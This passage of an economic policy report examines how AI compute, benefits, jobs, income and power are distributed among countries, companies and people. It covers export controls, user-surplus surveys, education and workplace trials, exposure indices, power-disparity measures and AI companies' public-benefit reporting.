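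| Tenants | The five developers only | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Tenants | The five developers and many tiny others | 0.02 | 48 |

When computing power is grouped by country, how the smaller holders are treated hardly matters because the American share dominates the sum. When it is grouped by owner, the effective number ranges from 2 to almost 9. It makes sense to count the five hyperscalers separately when studying prices, since they compete for customers, but as one when studying export policy, because the same government can give orders to all of them. Grouping every country outside China with the United States is an extreme case, since it assumes they would all follow American policy.

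The effective number of 48 tenants is too high because the calculation treats all users in the remaining 69% as tiny, when they include Google's advertising systems and other large users. The figure of 4.5 describes competition between leading developers but leaves out everyone else who needs compute.

### Is ownership becoming more concentrated?

Ownership became more concentrated in 2024 and 2025. The hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, while the share of Chinese companies fell.

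Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth does not by itself change how concentrated compute is, because the HHI would stay the same if every holder's compute grew at the same rate.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That rate is higher than recent sales suggest because the average includes the surge of 2023. At this rate, the stock grew about eightfold over the seven quarters in which the hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points. The hyperscalers' compute grew about ninefold, and everyone else's grew about sixfold even though their combined share fell from 37% to 29%.

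The trend may have slowed since then. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales to 53%. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, so a smaller share of Nvidia's sales doesn't necessarily mean a smaller share of all new compute.

OpenAI, the largest of the developers that rent computing power, has increased its share of the world's total. Its compute grew about 17-fold in two years, compared with roughly 11-fold for the world at Emberson's rate. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers' combined share may also grow.

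### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. The US government banned two of them, the A800 and H800, in October 2023, and a third, the H20, in April 2025. China accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the H800 was on sale and about 13% in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

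Huawei has replaced some of these chips with its own and is now the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by its chips' rated speed. But Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site.

Export controls have a larger effect on shares when chips are scarce. In *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), the think tank CNAS finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can build AI data centres. A chip that doesn't go to China then goes to another buyer, so controls raise other countries' shares as well as lowering China's. This is why exporters of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, must show that sales to China will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, a licensing condition described in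 Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. IFP argues that these sales almost certainly would, because H200s compete with newer chips for memory, packaging and factory time, for which some customers are offering double the usual price.

Smuggling offsets part of the effect of export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, enough to build one or two of the leading supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of China's total.

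Chinese companies can also get around the controls by renting chips in a third country. The chips' location and their owner's nationality don't show who is using them. American policymakers are increasingly interested in technology that verifies where a chip is, which could expose smuggling but wouldn't reveal whether a customer in China is renting a chip that is where it should be.

The US government has also tried to control the distribution of chips among friendly countries. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have capped exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the difficulty behind the rule: demand is too large for American companies to build data centres only at home, but every data centre abroad creates another opportunity to divert chips.

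### National computing programmes

Governments are trying to get more compute within their borders. According to Epoch AI, about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", but companies rather than governments own most of these chips. Such programmes can therefore spread compute across more countries without governments owning it.

India's programme mainly changes who can afford to rent AI chips. By late 2025, the government had arranged for researchers and start-ups to use about 38,000 chips at a subsidized price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Private cloud companies own the chips. If each was about as fast as an H100, they made up 0.2% of the world's AI compute.

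In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a study for the World Bank, Lokshin (2026) concludes that stable regulation, access to finance and the trust of foreign buyers matter more than cheap electricity for poor countries that hope to earn money by hosting compute for others. In the study's trade model of 85 countries, production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries because chips are the main expense and cost about the same everywhere. If electricity makes up 10 cents of every dollar of cost, for example, a country with half the usual electricity price saves 5 cents, and higher interest on its loans can easily cancel that saving.

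### Does a country need its own compute?

Countries can use AI heavily without owning much compute. Microsoft cites the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland as evidence that adoption can spread quickly in places that don't develop frontier models or have large data centres. Lokshin finds that a country saves little by producing compute at home, which supports renting it instead. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a poor country may gain more from spending on internet access than on chips.

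Anyone who rents computing power depends on both the supplier and the supplier's government. Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling new cloud services in Russia within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The order against Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off customers in friendly countries as well. The shortage of chips adds to the risk, and CNAS argues that it gives the United States more leverage.

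Renting computing power from several suppliers protects a country from one supplier's bankruptcy or price rise, but not from a government with authority over all of them. A country that rents equally from three American companies has an HHI of 0.33 by supplier but 1 by supplier nationality, and an order from Washington could affect all three. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats compute as a project for democracies to pursue together. A smaller democracy in such a group would still depend on its partners.

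Owning chips protects a country from only some cut-offs. Local hardware would not have restored access to Fable 5, because Anthropic does not release the model's parameters. But a country with its own chips could have switched to an open-weight model and lost only a few months of progress. Owners also need replacement chips, which leaves them exposed to supply disruptions. Although China makes many of its own chips, Epoch AI estimates that the country is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain.

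A country may be able to afford a small reserve of computing power. OpenAI ran its products for about a billion people in 2025 with roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.9 per thousand users. At that rate, a country with two million AI users would need around 1,700. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $50 million, excluding buildings and power. This rough estimate would be too low if people came to rely on agents, which need far more compute than a chatbot. The country could rent most of its compute and use the reserve to run an open-weight model for hospitals and government offices during a cut-off. The reserve would be far too small to train a frontier model, since it would be about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

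## Who gains from AI in learning, work, income and ownership

Companies can count chips, users and tokens, but nobody can observe a benefit directly, because a benefit is a difference:

benefit = (outcome with AI) − (outcome without AI)

A person's gain from AI is the difference between how they do with it and how they would have done without it, but researchers can observe only one of the two. If a student uses a chatbot all term and her mathematics score rises by ten points, part of the rise may be due to her teacher. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead, because people with higher incomes and more education are more likely to use AI and might have done better anyway. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so any large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the tool.

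Many of the gains also have no price. A clear explanation of a diagnosis adds nothing to GDP if it comes from a free chatbot. Some private gains are losses for somebody else. If AI improves one applicant's cover letter, she may get a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant, but a trial that follows only her will record only her gain.

### What free AI is worth to its users

Economists measure gains that prices don't capture as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $30 a month. If the same chatbot were free, the surplus would be $50.

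Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. In March 2026, each of 1,908 respondents got one randomly chosen offer between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the share who refused each amount. The median user would give up AI for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. The area under the curve up to $500 gives an average of $124.50 a month, and the total follows from:

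total surplus = (average value per month) × (number of users) × 12

With 115 million users, the value of generative AI to its users came to $172 billion a year in March 2026, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

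Users seem to get much more of this value than AI companies do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the American surplus with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion, about a twelfth as much. But that revenue figure is based on a forecast from July 2025, so it is probably much too low for 2026, and it leaves out what businesses pay.

The surplus is also very unevenly divided. Even if the 12% who refused $500 valued AI at only that amount, they would account for $60 of the $124.50 average, nearly half. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be only about $16 billion, hardly more than the revenue. The conclusion that users capture most of the value therefore depends on a minority who say they value AI very highly. Their choices were hypothetical, and people can more easily turn down $500 when the money isn't real.

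In a survey, how often people use AI best predicts how much they value it, while income is only weakly related. This suggests that poorer users gain at least as much as richer ones, because $50 is worth more to a poorer person, who should be quicker to accept it in exchange for giving up AI. But the survey covers only people in the United States who already use AI.

### Does AI help the strong or the weak?

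Trials can also show how the benefit depends on where people started. In the simplest version, researchers fit a line:

gain = a + b × (starting skill)

Starting skill is measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and a is the gain for someone of average starting skill. AI widens the gap between stronger and weaker people if b is positive and narrows it if b is negative.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half of 48 mathematics classes were to use Google's Gemini as a tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers prepared and led the lessons, and students shared devices in pairs. On tests set by an outside organization, students in these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The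 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

Stronger students gained more. The estimated gain rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation in a student's starting score. A student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06, so the gap between them grew by 0.39. Google & Fab AI equate the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. If students in rich countries gain less than that, the same tutor could narrow learning gaps between countries while widening them within classrooms.

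AI has sometimes helped less skilled workers the most. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of a large call centre, where agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. Less experienced and lower-skilled agents gained more than the rest. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes an AI navigation system that narrowed the productivity gap between high- and low-skilled taxi drivers by 14%.

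In a trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave small business owners an AI mentor that answered questions about running a business. According to the World Bank, the mentor improved the results of businesses that were already doing well and harmed those that were doing badly. Combining the two groups would have hidden both effects.

### What decides who gains

In Kenya, the weaker owners tended to follow generic chatbot advice that didn't suit their businesses. The stronger ones questioned the chatbot until they got advice that fitted their situation, and then carried it out better. The chatbot's usefulness depended on business judgement, which the weaker owners lacked.

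Using a call-centre assistant takes less of this judgement. It suggests a reply and the agent only has to decide whether to use it, so a beginner can give an answer that would otherwise take months of experience. A taxi driver with a navigation system has an even simpler choice. AI may therefore narrow gaps when it supplies the skill that less skilled people lack, and widen them when people need that skill to use it well. This explanation fits the four studies, but four is a small number. The researchers in the Sierra Leone study suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held some students back, which would also fit.

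Training and information can change who benefits from AI. The World Bank describes a study of business-accelerator start-ups in middle- and high-income countries. Teaching some of them how other firms had used AI successfully raised adoption by 44% and almost doubled revenue. Such start-ups are unusually ready to try new methods, so a market trader might gain much less from the same information.

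The gain also depends on how much of a job AI affects. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a task in 56% less time, while employees at 66 large firms saved 12% of the time they spent on email. If email takes up a tenth of the working week, this saves about 1% of the week. The highest figure in the World Bank's table of studies, 88%, comes from a survey that asked programmers how productive they felt.

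Workers may not benefit from even a large gain in their productivity. If a call centre with 100 agents handles the same number of calls and each agent resolves 15% more an hour, it needs only 87 of them. The benefit could go to the remaining agents as higher pay, to the owners as profit or to customers as lower prices. A trial that measures only issues resolved per hour can't show who receives the benefit.

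### Jobs and pay

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for effects of AI on employment in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up. They found no sign of widespread job losses. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, total employment at the sampled firms rose about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group rose about 4%.

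Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, this shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving, and base pay hardly adjusted. A measure of wage inequality such as the Gini coefficient could stay the same while young people's prospects get worse, because it leaves out anyone who never gets a first job and so has no wage.

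The cause is less certain than the pattern. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they control for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mainly complements workers.

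Other parts of their evidence are weaker. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require. Graduates may therefore be struggling for other reasons, or the education a job requires may indicate how well AI can do it. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, which overrepresent large firms and occupations exposed to AI.

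Several other studies find little effect on total employment in exposed occupations. The effect on young workers could still be large, because they are a small part of the workforce. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom. The World Bank considers the evidence on total demand for labour in rich countries inconclusive.

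In poorer countries, the effects on jobs seem smaller so far. The World Bank cites a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies, which found that after ChatGPT's release, listings for the roles AI can most easily replace declined in high-income countries but showed no statistically significant change elsewhere. Job advertisements cover poor countries badly, since many people there find work informally. In South Asia, a partial exception, monthly listings for the white-collar occupations AI can most readily replace fell by about 20%. Few people there have such jobs, but they are among the best available. New jobs are also concentrated in rich countries. In early 2025, the share of jobs requiring AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones.

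### Who owns AI companies

If AI shifts income from workers to owners, the distribution of ownership matters more. The World Bank reports early evidence of such a shift in the European Union, where a doubling of AI innovation in a region is associated with a 0.6% to 1.6% fall in workers' share of income. Because that share averages 52%, the fall is less than one percentage point. Regions that invent AI may also differ from others in ways that affect wages.

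Ownership of shares is far more unequal than wages. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 10% of American households hold about 88% of the company shares that households own, and the poorer half holds about 1%. This implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.8. If AI companies' shares are spread the same way, the richest 10% receive about $88 of every $100 that those companies pay to American households as shareholders.

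These figures cover shares in all companies, so they are only a proxy for ownership of AI. Pension funds also hold shares for people who own none directly, which spreads the gains somewhat more widely. But ordinary savers have had little chance to buy shares in AI developers before they list on a stock exchange. Until then, employees, large companies and investment funds hold most of the shares.

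The non-profit OpenAI Foundation is an unusual owner because its purpose is to benefit everybody. Its 2025 stake of about $130 billion comes to roughly $16 for each person on Earth. Spending the money on medical research could help people more than sending everyone $16, but the stake is too small to spread the wealth from AI evenly by itself.

Profits are a poor guide to what owners gain while AI companies are investing heavily. A company can lose money every year and still make its shareholders rich if its share price rises. Some of the losses come from offering free plans, so the company may create consumer surplus for many people while the increase in its value goes to a few. Voting power over the company's decisions needs a separate measure.

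Most of the leading AI companies are American, but investors in other countries can own shares in them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in the big American technology companies, on behalf of fewer than six million people. The poorest countries have few savings to invest this way.

Poorer countries take part in the AI industry mostly as suppliers. The World Bank estimates that low- and middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia, account for about a third of exports of the goods that AI depends on, such as chips and electronics. This share overstates what they gain, because the value of an export includes imported parts, and the profit may go to a foreign owner. Wages can be very low at the bottom of the supply chain. In 2023, some Kenyans who labelled training data for frontier models earned between $1.32 and $2.00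 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

### Exposure in 141 countries

Wages and profits take years to show the effects of a new technology, so many international comparisons use exposure instead. Murugan and colleagues calculate it for 141 countries from the mix of jobs in each:

national exposure = Σ (share of workers in occupation j) × (exposure of occupation j)

If 20% of a country's workers have office jobs with an exposure of 0.5 and 80% have farm jobs with an exposure of 0.1, national exposure is 0.18. Actual national scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large financial sector. The share of white-collar jobs accounts for 91% of the variation between countries. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with separate data for each, mainly because more women work in offices and sales. India and Pakistan are exceptions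 because women there are more likely to work in farming or household businesses.

A country can also be exposed through its emigrants. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but its emigrants in Russia send home the equivalent of 37% of its GDP. Murugan and colleagues find that including this income puts Tajikistan above the average, because workers in Russia are highly exposed.

The scores for occupations come from the International Labour Organization, whose researchers asked 1,640 workers whether AI could automate various tasks. They then trained a model to extend the workers' judgements to almost 30,000 tasks in Polish job descriptions. Applying the results worldwide assumes that people in the same occupation do similar work everywhere. A bookkeeper in Burundi who keeps paper ledgers gets the same score as one in Warsaw who uses a spreadsheet.

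Exposure is at most a forecast of where AI could change work. It doesn't measure benefit, because a high score may mean that a doctor saves an hour a day or that a translator loses her job. Murugan and colleagues stress that their index does not predict adoption, wages or net job losses. The index correlates strongly with AI usage data from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but richer countries have both more exposed jobs and more AI use, and neither exposure nor use shows that anyone is better off.

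The World Bank separates jobs that AI might automate from jobs it might make more productive. The first two rows of the table give its figures, as reported in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026). The last row shows how many internet users had started using ChatGPT by April 2025.

| Measure | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation | 14.2% | 4.5% |
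| Jobs AI could make more productive | over 18% | over 16% |
| Internet users who use ChatGPT | nearly 25% | 0.7% to 5.8%, depending on income group |

On exposure alone, poorer countries seem to have better prospects, with more than three jobs that AI could improve for each one it might automate, compared with about 1.3 in rich countries. These gains require people to use AI, however, and internet users in high-income countries were 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, although their jobs were only about three times as exposed. The 36-fold figure may be too high, because the estimate counts internet addresses and people in rich countries often have several devices.

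### Forecasts of income by country

Economists turn exposure into forecasts of income by adding assumptions about how well each country can use AI. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) did this for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *The Global Impact of AI*. In their model, a country's productivity gain depends on its exposure, its preparedness (skills, institutions and digital infrastructure) and its access to chips and data. They expect AI to raise GDP over ten years by 1.3% to nearly 4% worldwide and by 1.9% to 5.6% in the United States. Advanced economies would gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. If poorer countries have limited access to the technology, the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries.

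The modelled effect is small compared with existing inequality. Average income in the United States is about 140 times that in Malawi. If American income rose by 5.6% and Malawian income by half as much, the ratio would rise to 144. However, the assumed productivity gains date from April 2025 and could be far too low, because AI has improved quickly since then. Rich countries also gain more in this model because it assumes a smaller boost for countries with low exposure, preparedness or access. The forecast estimates the effect of that assumption but doesn't test it, and it leaves out inequality within countries.

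In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing economies. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. At that pace, the ratio of rich countries' output to theirs would take about 56 years to halve, instead of about 25. AI could therefore make both groups richer while slowing the rate at which poorer countries catch up.

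Some countries could lose out at first. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models a region in which well-prepared economies adopt AI early and grow at once. The others adopt it later, and until then a higher cost of capital slows their growth. The divergence is temporary in principle but could last a long time. BIS's *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) finds that gains also vary widely among developing countries depending on their preparedness, so the group's average is a poor forecast for any one country.

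By one World Bank method, lower adoption accounts for two thirds of the difference in productivity gains between rich and poorer countries, and lower exposure for one third. In a few years, a government can do more about adoption than about exposure, which depends on the country's mix of jobs. In the World Bank's main scenario, the adoption gap still widens from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035. The ratio of adoption in rich countries to adoption in poorer ones would fall, however, because adoption grows more than tenfold in poorer countries but can grow at most about fourfold in rich ones, where at least 24% of people already use AI.

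## Combined indices and the link to concentration of power

Measures of AI use, price, compute and income often point in different directions, so it is tempting to merge them into one score per country. The makers of such a combined index choose indicators, convert them to a common scale, give each one a weight and add up the results. The usual conversion sets the lowest country to 0 and the highest to 1:

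scaled value = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

index = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each z is a scaled value, and the weights w add up to 1. The table shows two imaginary countries, first with equal weights and then with 40% for infrastructure and 60% for skills.

| Country | Infrastructure | Skills | Equal weights | 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
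| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

A leads when infrastructure has more than about 43% of the weight, and B leads below that. The right weight depends on what the index is for, so data can't determine it.

The scale can reverse a ranking too. Suppose the lowest infrastructure value is zero, and a new country joins the index with twice the previous leader's infrastructure. Every other country's infrastructure score halves. With equal weights, A drops to 0.43 and B to 0.48, so B overtakes A although nothing has changed in either country.

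Adding indicators together also lets a strength cancel a weakness. A country with perfect AI laws and no electricity would average 0.5 on those two indicators. The Human Development Index avoids this by multiplying its components, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Index makers can also recalculate the ranks under many plausible weights and publish the range. A country's rank is meaningful if it stays within a narrow range, such as 5th to 8th, rather than moving between 5th and 40th.

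### What readiness indices measure

The best-known combined indices measure how well prepared countries are for AI. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies and averages scores in four areas: digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, scores governments. The 2024 edition of its index averaged three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure.

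In the 2024 Oxford Insights index, a government without a national AI strategy could gain about 8 points out of 100 by publishing one, whether or not anybody carried it out. Having a strategy was the only indicator in one of the four equally weighted parts of the government pillar, and that pillar made up a third of the total score.

A country's preparedness for AI can differ widely from its use of AI. The United States scores well above the United Arab Emirates on the IMF's index, but by Microsoft's estimates people in the Emirates are more than twice as likely to use AI. The IMF's index could still predict well which countries will gain most from AI in ten years. To find out, researchers would have to check whether countries with high scores in 2023 later gained more than equally rich countries with low scores.

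None of this measures power. Readiness indices score each country separately, but power is a relationship between actors, so a country could be well prepared to use AI that someone else controls.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

In September 2025, five researchers proposed the AI Power Disparity Index, which starts from this relationship and would measure how far one actor's wishes change what another actor does. It relies mainly on a framework that the political scientist Robert Dahl published in 1957, which divides one actor's power over another into bases, means, scope and degree. The researchers add a fifth component, the cost to each side. The table applies the framework to an example that is not in the proposal, the American order of June 2026 that barred foreigners from two Claude models.

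| Dimension | Meaning | The US government's power over Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources that A can draw on | Legal authority over exports |
| Means | How A uses them | An order to bar foreign nationals |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | Whom Anthropic serves |
| Degree | How much A changes the chance of each action | Close to 1 |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to exert influence | Some friction with allies |
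| Cost to B | What it costs B to comply | Lost sales and customers' trust |

Degree has a simple formula:

degree = P(B acts if A intervenes) − P(B acts if A does not)

Anthropic would almost certainly not have blocked foreigners of its own accord, so the probability of a block rose from about 0 to 1. Few cases are this clear, because researchers rarely know what B would otherwise have done. The cost to B is also ambiguous, because the proposal defines it in one place as the cost of complying and in another as the cost of refusing. A high cost of refusing makes A more powerful, while a high cost of complying gives B a reason to resist.

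The researchers suggest comparing at least four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relationships, and measuring each relationship on six dimensions makes 72 entries. The researchers note that the technology sector contains both giants and start-ups, and that the final index could divide it into, say, ten actors. That would raise the total to 156 relationships and 936 entries. Dividing the sector seems necessary for studying concentration, because one company could take over all its competitors without changing the power of the sector as a whole.

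No formula yet exists for combining the entries. The researchers doubt that a single number could describe an actor's total power, since a company's money and a government's laws may not be comparable. They propose publishing a profile of each actor, a set of scores for each relationship and a written explanation. A panel of experts would choose the groups, indicators and data through the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity should stop prominent experts from dominating, but the panel would include people from the companies whose power it is trying to measure.

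Nobody has filled in any of the entries yet. The researchers completed the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on combined indices, which is to define the concept. They provisionally judge that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing cheaper hardware, rising private investment and the wide availability of capable models. Companies, however, usually present wide availability as a way of spreading power.

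A government should have more power to make rules than a company does, so an equal balance is not the goal and falling scores would not always be good news. The index also focuses on power that actors exercise, but some of the most important power in AI may never be exercised. If a ministry drops a plan to tax an AI company because its hospitals depend on that company's models, there is no order or threat to record.

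### Agentic inequality

AI agents could turn differences in access into differences in power more directly. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) defines its title term as disparities in power and outcomes that come from differences along three dimensions: access to agents, their quality and their number.

Availability covers whether an agent is offered where a person lives and whether that person can afford and operate it. An agent needs both a model and software that connects it to other systems. Quality includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability, disposition and access to tools such as databases and payment systems. Whether a disposition helps or harms depends on the task. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once.

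A simple model illustrates why quantity matters. If one agent has a chance p of solving a problem, and n agents try independently, then:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10%, at least one of ten agents succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of 50 more than 99% of the time. If their owner can recognize the right answer, someone with ten weak agents would therefore succeed more often than someone with a single agent that succeeds half the time. But if all the agents make the same mistakes, 50 of them are no better than one. Sharp and colleagues cite research finding that adding agents helps more on harder tasks, but much less when the agents are very alike.

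Agents also compete with each other. A neighbour's better tutor doesn't make a student's own algebra lessons worse, but in a negotiation one side's gain can be the other's loss. Suppose a seller would accept $800 for a motorbike and a buyer would pay up to $1,000. If the seller's agent is much better, the price might end up at $950. Giving both sides better agents could leave the price there, because it depends on the difference between them. A guaranteed minimum of AI for everyone may be enough for learning, but it does much less for people who have to bargain against a bank or a landlord.

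*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports early evidence that the side with the weaker agent predictably loses. It mentions two remedies: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The second seems hard to achieve without regulation, since a company with a strong agent has little reason to agree to a fair match.

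It also makes the opposite case, that agents could do much to reduce the great power online platforms already have over their users. A shopper whose agent compares every store no longer depends on the order in which one platform lists its products. Sharp and colleagues add that agents could help people on low incomes fill in forms and claim benefits they are entitled to. But the platforms decide which agents may connect to their systems, so they could block the ones that threaten their business.

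Dependence can make all of these differences more important. A company that loses its agents for a day can go back to its lawyers and accountants, but someone who has only the agent has no substitute. Sharp and colleagues treat dependence as an amplifier of the other dimensions rather than a separate one.

"Agentic Inequality" describes many of the technologies behind such inequality as largely unmeasured and proposes some indicators: rates of agent use by income and place, the difference in test scores between free and paid agents, and results from controlled contests between stronger and weaker agents. The test-score gap would be the easiest to measure, because anyone with a free and a paid account could give both agents the same tasks. Measuring use by income would require surveys that ask about agents separately from chatbots. Only the contests would show how much a gap in quality disadvantages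 the side with the weaker agent.

### How companies report on themselves

AI companies have the data that outsiders lack, and some of them now publish assessments of their own effect on the world. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides the company's aims into five pillars, the fifth of which is that everyone shares in AI's benefits. In the longer wording, the benefits "reach people everywhere" and the opportunities AI creates "are distributed". This sets no standard of evenness, because opportunities could be "distributed" even if one country got 99% of them.

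In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, offers evidence that benefits are already arriving. The table lists some of the Anthropic figures she cites and who outside the company could confirm them.

| Figure in the foreword | What it measures | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization's Africa office writes an Ebola report in under an hour instead of up to a day | Time saved on one task | The World Health Organization |
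| Dashboards in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases | A problem that health workers can now see | The International Rescue Committee |
| Cyberdefenders found more than 33,000 serious security flaws | Work done, before any repairs | The software's developers |
| 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries described what they want from AI | Hopes of people who already use Claude | Researchers, if Anthropic shares the answers |

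Several of these are valuable, and two concern very poor countries, where most measures of AI use are low. But they are success stories, so they don't show how benefits are divided between countries or people. The dashboards in Burkina Faso also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care, while only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The benefit will be any mothers and babies who survive because the team acts on this, and counting them would require a comparison with similar districts.

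Anthropic's Gini coefficient of Claude use across countries bears on the company's fifth pillar, and by March 2026 it showed use becoming less even. Outsiders can check the population figures behind the coefficient but not the number of conversations. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot with outside researchers, but even they could not independently confirm that the sample was sound, because Anthropic collected the data for them.

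Some of Anthropic's other commitments are easier to verify because they concern money. *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) describes an Anthropic programme that will train 1,000 people at the start of their careers and pay them to work for American non-profits for a year. Anthropic has committed an initial $150 million, or $150,000 per fellow. This spending is an input, and the outcome is whether the fellows and the non-profits end up better off. If there are more qualified applicants than places, Anthropic could choose fellows by lottery and later compare their careers with those of the applicants who were not chosen.

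Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announces a fund that will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value tripled, the fund's total stake could reach 9% (two additions) if each step is 50% above the last, or 13% (four additions) if each step is half the baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the fund could spread wealth widely without giving anyone outside the company a say in how to spend it.

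OpenAI has published relevant information in several places, including its tax returns and its Signals data on usage. The plan that Altman and Pachocki set out in June 2026 includes goals that an indicator could track, such as a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, but gives no indicators or dates for them. The only goal with a date is for OpenAI's own research, where AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the work by March 2028.

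Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated public benefit. OpenAI completed its conversion to this form in Delaware (NYU Law, 2026). Delaware law requires such a company to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders and without an outside standard or auditor. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests, which leaves the people the benefit is meant for without that right.

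The companies also choose the benefit and can reword it. According to Delaware records discussed by Willison (2026), Anthropic's 2021 charter aimed at the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while the current version refers to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither version mentions how evenly people should share the benefit. Willison also points out that Anthropic, unlike a non-profit, doesn't have to file annual public documents with the US tax authority.

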